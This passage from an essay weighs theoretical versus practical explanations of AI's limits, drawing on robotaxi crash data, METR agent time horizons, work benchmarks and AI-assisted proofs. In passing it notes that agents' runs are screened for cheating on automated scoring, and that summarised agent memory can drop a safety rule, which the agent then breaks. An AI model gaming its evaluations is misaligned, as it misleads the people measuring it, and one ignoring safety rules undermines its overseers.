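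Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection. They say nobody can model, even roughly, how a parrot looking for food masters a situation it has never met without trial and error. This is a gap in what scientists know. But scientists trained networks that recognise cats without being able to explain how people do it, so the gap does not show that a machine must lack the parrot's ability.

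In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests on fresh material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words missing from their training data. They think most current benchmarks do not use fresh material. The evidence is already against their prediction. Almost any long question that a user types is a sequence nobody has written before, and language models routinely answer such questions. These models have also proved theorems whose proofs did not exist when they were trained. Results in the physical world are more mixed. Figure's robot did chores in homes it had never seen, but succeeded in only 56% of trials.

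### Driverless cars

Rapaport quotes a passage from Landgrebe and Smith's book in which they write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and that complex systems make this impossible. Rapaport answered that people are not perfect drivers, and that a better question is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of new kinds.

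Early forecasts for self-driving cars were far too optimistic. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

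Two accidents illustrate what slowed the self-driving car industry. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The human supervisor was not watching the road. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped and then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions, but she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

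By 2026, driverless cars had driven enough to be compared with human drivers. Waymo publishes its own analysis, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately studied an earlier period. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the IIHS results.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
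| Crashes that a person would usually report to the police | not in the main results | 68% fewer than human drivers |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 95% fewer | not reported |

In Waymo's data, the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. They had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

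The comparison has weaknesses. Its human side includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. In the IIHS study the cars did 4% worse than people in Austin, though on few miles. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and covers only cities with no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drove only on urban roads that the company had already mapped. These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for city streets. Without a proof of safety or a full model of traffic, the cars still injure far fewer people than human drivers do, which is the standard Rapaport proposed.

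### How many miles it takes

Fatal crashes are a harder matter because they are so rare. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure on each mile, and it drives n miles without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So after n clean miles one can be 95% confident that

p < 3/n

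To show with 95% confidence that its car fails less than once per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a failure, by the statistical rule of three. If the car fails once along the way, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a comparison with them requires hundreds of millions of miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would show only that its death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not yet driven far enough to give separate results for fatal crashes. The fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace 300 million would take a year and a half. Waymo's engineers change the software during that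 time, and strictly speaking each change produces a different driver with its own record. The calculation also assumes that future miles will be like past ones, so a clean record on dry city streets proves little about safety on an icy freeway.

### Where the cars still fail

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped them in all five. Waymo also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day, which in practice means it has to correct the software.

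One of the incidents involved a "traffic break", in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting one for the first time after moving to California. Hogan did not know what it was, but inferred from the lights and the swerving that the officer did not want to be overtaken, and stayed behind. In the Waymo incident, the car tried to get past, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that it was briefly on the hard shoulder before the police blocked that too.

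Hogan had the ability that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, and the machine did not. Hogan knew nothing about traffic breaks but a good deal about police officers. A language model that has read about police work would probably give the right advice if someone described the scene, but a car has to work out what is happening from its own sensors and act within seconds.

The other recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. In May 2026 a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Something then briefly hid the officer from view, the car moved, and there was a collision. Most drivers would assume that an officer they can no longer see still wants them to wait. Logicians working on the frame problem struggled to state the same assumption, that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

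Such failures are rare, so the cars can have them and still outperform human drivers overall. TecnoAndroid reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. If the fleet had kept up its spring mileage, it would have driven about 22 million miles in that time, or two million per incident. That is more than two human lifetimes of driving. However, only some of those miles were on freeways, so the incident rate there must have been higher.

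Fixing one failure has not always prevented similar ones. Waymo recalled its cars in June because several had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It resumed freeway trips in the summer and had much the same problem by October. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a similar pattern with school buses. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations under investigation happened after the update.

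A rare event can also affect every car at once. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Engineers had programmed the cars to treat a dark light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. But many cars stopped and asked remote staff for help, as they do when they are unsure, and the staff could not keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Stopping to ask for help works well in an unfamiliar situation as long as few cars need help at the same time.

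Waymo chooses the conditions its cars drive in and withdraws the cars when those conditions prove too hard. According to IIHS, no vehicle can yet drive itself in all conditions. In July 2026 Waymo announced preparations for driverless trips in Denver, where it snows every winter. Waymo's safety figures will not apply there until its fleet has driven in snow.

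## Long tasks and accumulated errors

A Waymo car that is unsure can stop and wait for help, and its trip is usually over within an hour. Many jobs take longer. Moving a small firm's accounts to new software, for example, means finding the old records, matching hundreds of entries, settling the odd cases and producing figures that the tax office will accept. Companies now give such jobs to AI agents, which are language models that operate a computer by themselves. An agent reads the instructions, runs a command and uses the result to choose the next one. It often repeats this hundreds of times, so it can get nearly every step right and still fail at the job.

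### The arithmetic of many steps

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step makes the whole task fail, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To finish 90% of hundred-step jobs, an agent needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%, on each step. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it would raise the share of hundred-step jobs finished from 37% to 90%.

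Checking has the same effect. If an agent with 99% success per step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, errors survive in only 0.1% of steps, and

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

If a final test can show whether the whole job came out right, the agent can also start again after a failure. With a 37% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of five attempts succeeds about 90% of the time. This helps in programming, where a computer can run the code and report errors.

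*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes from the formula that every model must fall below any reliability target if the job is long enough. That follows only if some errors are never repaired. Suppose an agent makes an error every 100 steps on average, but notices each one and repairs it about 20 steps later. There are then on average 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 unrepaired errors at any moment. The chance that there are none is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, whether the agent has taken a hundred steps or ten thousand. People write books this way, correcting mistakes as they go, but nobody can unsend an email to the wrong customer, so errors of that kind do add up.

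### When errors are not independent

The formula also assumes that one error does not make the next more likely. In the long runs that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* examined, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. An agent that misreads a column of dates at step 30 may do every later sum correctly and still get the wrong result.

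Agents also fail some tasks every time. The non-profit METR tests how long a task AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent running GPT-5 did on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. Given six attempts at each task, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six would come out the same way on only 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, of the tasks. Most of these failures were therefore not random slips, and starting again would not have helped.

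*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It describes runs that either go well or go badly off course, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which presents a benchmark that adds steps to tasks until agents fail, found that differences between kinds of work make it hard to define a single length at which agents break down.

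More capable models are not always more reliable. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks of four lengths. The models ranked differently on capability than on reliability. The strongest models broke down mid-run at the highest rate, which the paper attributes to their trying more ambitious strategies.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are the best-known attempt to put a number on how long a job AI can do. The method works as follows:

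1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person counts for less.
2. An agent gets the same instructions. A program scores its results, and people look through suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time that people needed.
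4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

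The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons of Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58. The table compares this curve with what the compounding formula would predict if errors came at a steady rate per hour of human work.

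| Length of task | Steady rate of error | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |

The model failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than it would if errors compounded at a constant rate. This would be expected if success depends on the kind of task as well as its length.

Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. A model that improves on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower its 80% horizon. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 did no better at 80% than older models.

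In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%, and that unreliability has been the main problem with these systems. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a task that takes a person about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve should not be extended that far. METR replies that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, all very short, and that it expects the trend there to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. An employer who needs 99% reliability learns little from the 50% and 80% figures.

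*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 it had reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, but the model solved so many of the hardest tasks that the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Since May, METR has marked every figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

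The estimated horizons also depend on the statistical model. When METR (2026) corrected its model, its estimates of recent horizons fell by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling early in the record may thus represent less progress than a doubling now.

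In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new measurement that uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, but the result is well above the 24 hours that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave in January as her middle estimate for the end of 2026. She gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

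### What real jobs add

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It compares its agents to a new hire or a freelancer, not to an employee who knows the project. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the results nearly useless as a guide to real work, and he cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, most put no tight limit on resources, and very few penalize a single mistake. His conclusion is too strong, since an agent that fails clean tasks would surely fail messy ones too. But a pass on a clean task doesn't show whether the agent could do the job in an office.

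Real instructions are often unclear, so a worker has to know when to ask. Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two reports a manager wants. Asking takes ten minutes, and writing the wrong report wastes five hours. Guessing would waste an hour on average, so the agent should ask. But an agent that asks about every small doubt saves the manager little work. To decide when to ask, an agent needs an accurate sense of how likely it is to be wrong, which models that confidently state invented facts lack.

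Long tasks also strain an agent's memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's record outgrows the window, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed, so it has GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier record. Lost details can be dangerous as well as inefficient. According to *The Horizon Gap*, a summary that keeps only what helps with the task may drop a safety rule from the original instructions, because the rule doesn't come up until the agent breaks it. Adding memory doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond pass@1* found that the memory aids it tested made agents less reliable on long tasks in every case.

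Finally, the agent has to judge its own work, because it will not catch nine errors in ten if it cannot tell good work from bad. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations of AI for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of them good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this sort, so the trend is hard to judge.

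### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses jobs that clients paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test's 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. An agent has to complete each project in full. People then compare its work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

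The best agent scored 2.5% when the test appeared in 2025. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, or about 39 of the 240 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since. The test is strict, because a project that needs an hour of corrections counts as a failure. The low scores also reflect more than the length of the projects, since many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text.

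Scores are much higher on shorter written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI output on text tasks from ordinary occupations. In mid-2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by 2025 at more than 70%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests of office work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect real usefulness to rise with scores. But the tasks are clearly defined and come with most of what is needed to do them, so in their view even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over an occupation.

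### How far benchmarks run ahead of use

SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, asks a model to fix a reported bug in a real program, then runs the program's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such programs rejected about half of the fixes that passed. They objected to poor code quality or violations of the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. METR also found that agents' scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

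OpenAI has published figures on the jobs that its own researchers hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished without help:

| Human time the job would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents were still failing at about half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon, while METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was a working week. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. In September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" able to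 do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is compatible with the October results only if "able" means that the agent sometimes succeeds.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible assignments and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting fully for that would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Some of the remaining gap may come from the extrapolation, because the 80% horizons for the newest models are predicted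 from general capability scores, not measured.

### Ordinary engineering or a missing ability

The speed of change in 2026 favours the view that engineers can close the gap by doing more of what they already do. OpenAI's agents did better in October on jobs of four to eight hours than they had in March on jobs half as long. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in eight months. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools that engineers built around the models, such as programs that run and verify code. These tools do the kind of checking that lets a system with 99% accuracy per step complete 90% of its jobs, and engineers can keep adding them. The gains are smaller where results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that training by trial and reward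 is harder to apply to such work.

Others think that agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, and that better checking will not supply it. A language model's internal weights normally stop changing when its training ends. An employee absorbs hundreds of corrections in six months at a firm and works faster as a result, but an agent starts its hundredth day there with the same weights it had on its first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

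Notes can record facts, such as that a certain supplier always sends its invoice twice, but they are poor at recording skills, for the same reason that programmers could not write rules for recognising a face. A company could instead retrain the model on a record of its work, but one firm has few examples to train on, and training on new material can damage the model's old abilities. A defender of ordinary engineering can answer that agents improve anyway because developers release a better model every few months, though this doesn't make them better at one particular firm's ways of working.

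Each task in the tests above starts afresh, so those tests can't settle this. A direct test would give an agent fifty jobs in a row for the same client and compare the last ten with the first ten. The nearest evidence is a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and a further 1% cut took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. Agents gave better value than people on small budgets but fell behind as spending rose, and the best of them broke even with people at about $3,300.

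The contestants had spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. People understand a program better after their ideas fail, which may be why the contestants kept making progress after the agents stopped. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%, even though none of the six models could learn on the job.

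## Which explanation fits the record of progress

In METR's training contest, the newer agents made progress where the older ones had made none, although the theorems about undecidability had not changed. One contest proves little, but we can make the same comparison across the whole record of AI by working out what we should expect to see if each explanation were true.

### What each explanation predicts

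Undecidability alone does not imply any order of progress, because it is a property of general problems and not of particular cases. Blaming it for slow progress requires assuming that problems undecidable in general are also hard in ordinary cases. If so, machines should have learned early to fold towels, a task to which no undecidability theorem applies, and only much later to prove theorems and work out what programs do.

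If undecidability is what has made AI hard, more computing power should help erratically. A program that lists every possible proof will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. But no algorithm can calculate, for every statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one, because searching up to that limit would settle whether the statement can be proved. Progress should therefore stall for long, unpredictable periods, and questions that one system can't answer should also be beyond other systems and people.

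If the obstacle were intractability, AI should have been late to solve large puzzles and make long plans, and more computing power should let it handle only slightly larger cases. It should succeed on nearly all small cases, and its success rate should fall steeply beyond a certain size.

If AI is hard for practical reasons, abilities should arrive first where examples are plentiful and a program can check answers immediately. Progress should jump when somebody supplies the missing data or method, and the remaining failures should involve rare situations, physical contact and work that nobody can check quickly.

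| | Undecidability | Intractability | Practical hardness | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that come last | proving theorems, predicting what programs do | large puzzles, long plans | those with little data or slow feedback | theorem proving came well before housework |
| Effect of more computing and data | unpredictable stalls | slightly larger cases | large jumps | large jumps, such as ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months |
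| Typical failure | the same questions defeat every system and people | small cases succeed, large ones fail | rare, physical or unchecked work | mostly rare, physical or unchecked work, with some decline on longer tasks |

### Why mathematics should have resisted

Mathematics is the best test, because undecidability applies to it directly: no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, drew a prediction from results of this kind:

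1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. Computability and complexity theory rank problems by difficulty, and the rank of the general problem of finding proofs accurately measures how hard that work is.
3. The general problem ranks very high. For the usual axioms, it is undecidable.
4. A problem with such a rank is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use.

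They concluded that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Dean and Naibo saw that step 2 might fail because the questions mathematicians actually ask might be easier, or harder, than the general case. They compare this to testing whether a number is prime. Testing a large number takes some work, but numbers of the form 2^m − 1 have their own quick test. For 127, which is 2^7 − 1, one starts with 4, then five times squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 127. The results are 14, 67, 42, 111 and 0, and the final 0 shows that 127 is prime.

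Dean and Naibo also addressed the successes computers already had. In 2016, for example, a SAT solver showed that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Dean and Naibo classed such results as brute force, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. They argued that this method can settle only statements of a simple logical form, for which one finite object or calculation is enough. The substantial open questions they listed included the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

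### What AI proved in 2026

The first famous problem to be solved was one that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point well inside has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight points when the signs and order vary. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all these distances 1. Numbers that can be written as such sums in more ways give each point more partners, but the number of partners grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs stays below n^1.01 once n is large enough, and that the same is true for any other exponent above 1.

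In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It was a general-purpose model that nobody had designed for mathematics, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026). Nine mathematicians verified and simplified the proof, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, describe. The model replaced the whole numbers with a series of richer number systems. For a system of size f, the resulting arrangement has at most A^f points and at least B^f/2 unit pairs, where A and B are fixed and B is larger than A. Therefore

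number of pairs ≥ ½ × n^(log B / log A)

The exponent stays fixed above 1 as f grows, which Erdős had thought impossible. In the simplified version it is about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. This formula guarantees more pairs than points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits, so nobody could have found the result by trying arrangements on a computer.

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, explained why people had missed it. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well. Few people met all four conditions, none of which is a limit on computation.

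The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) leaves every area unchanged, and another polynomial rule, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial rule multiplies all areas or volumes by the same non-zero factor, some polynomial rule undoes it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted this in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

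The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for some 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved in September that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid at rest can develop a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite in finite time. The company set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that flows stay smooth, passed the most useful findings between them, and had an answer after 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made heavy use of AI to generate a proof without the outside force, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

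All three results are constructions that refute a hoped-for rule. W. T. Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, was relieved in May to learn that the unit distance result was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would have needed a major new idea.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed that comfort. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. By his account, he chose the setting and two ideas to combine, and Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified it a day later. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm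 that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran it through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

Few people had expected an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. One week before the announcement, forecasters predicted 2035, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

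### Whether this was brute force

The Riemann hypothesis does not have the simple form that Dean and Naibo described. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to a claim about every whole number n. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The claim is that

sum of the divisors of n ≤ H + e^H × ln H

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A computer could test one number after another forever and would refute the hypothesis if it found a single failure, but it could never prove the hypothesis this way.

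A defender could answer that the search for the proof was itself brute force on a larger scale, but brute force could have worked only if the proof lay very close to what experts already knew. Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how long a hint an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hint has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since the expert could also try all 2^k possible hints. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes. Even if the agents had tested a different hint with every token, they could have exhausted only the hints of up to about 37 bits, or roughly five typed characters. If the proof needed a longer hint, the agents must have chosen well what to try.

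Both possibilities count against step 2 of Dean and Naibo's argument. The rank of the general problem depends on its worst cases, and questions that people had considered among the hardest in mathematics turned out to be within reach. These were not isolated successes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released at once in October, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.

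Part of their argument still holds. There will always be open questions, and the Collatz conjecture, which was also on their list, was still open in October. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. Undecidability rules this out in the strict sense, for people as well as machines.

### What more computing and better methods achieved

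Test scores show how abilities respond to effort. Tier 4 is the most difficult level of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

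ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday cleverness. It puts a player into small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported at the launch in March 2026 that people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's figures, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The software around the model therefore accounted for about thirty points, which no theorem would lead one to expect.

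Computing grew quickly in the same period. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Such a gain means that a developer needs about a sixth of the computing to match last year's result. If one developer's computing kept pace with chip sales, the two trends together would amount to

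2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year

Over the fourteen months of the FrontierMath comparison, that is about 24-fold. A planner that tries every sequence of actions, with ten possible actions at each step, could use it to look 1.4 steps further ahead. Test scores do not measure how far ahead a system searches, and many of the problems may have been about equally hard, so a small gain in search depth could have solved many of them at once. The length of the tasks that agents finish is a better guide. By METR's latest measure, it doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, whereas exhaustive search would increase it by a fixed amount each year.

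Better methods seem to have mattered more than larger computers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. A shortage of methods is one form of practical hardness, and researchers could not have removed it so fast if solving the problems always took at least a very large amount of computation.

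### The failures that remain

Failures of the kind the theorems describe do occur, but they occur on cases such as the Gödel programs, which theorists designed to make a checker fail, and Antihydra, which neither people nor machines have solved.

Failures outside the laboratory look different. Robots break dishes despite being told that the dishes are fragile, driverless cars enter closed lanes, and agents carry an early mistake through a long job. These failures vary between systems and diminish when someone supplies what the system lacked, as happened when Figure trained its robot on videos of people.

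Intractability fits the record a little better than undecidability, because success declines as tasks get longer. But the decline METR measured is too gradual for exhaustive search to explain.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

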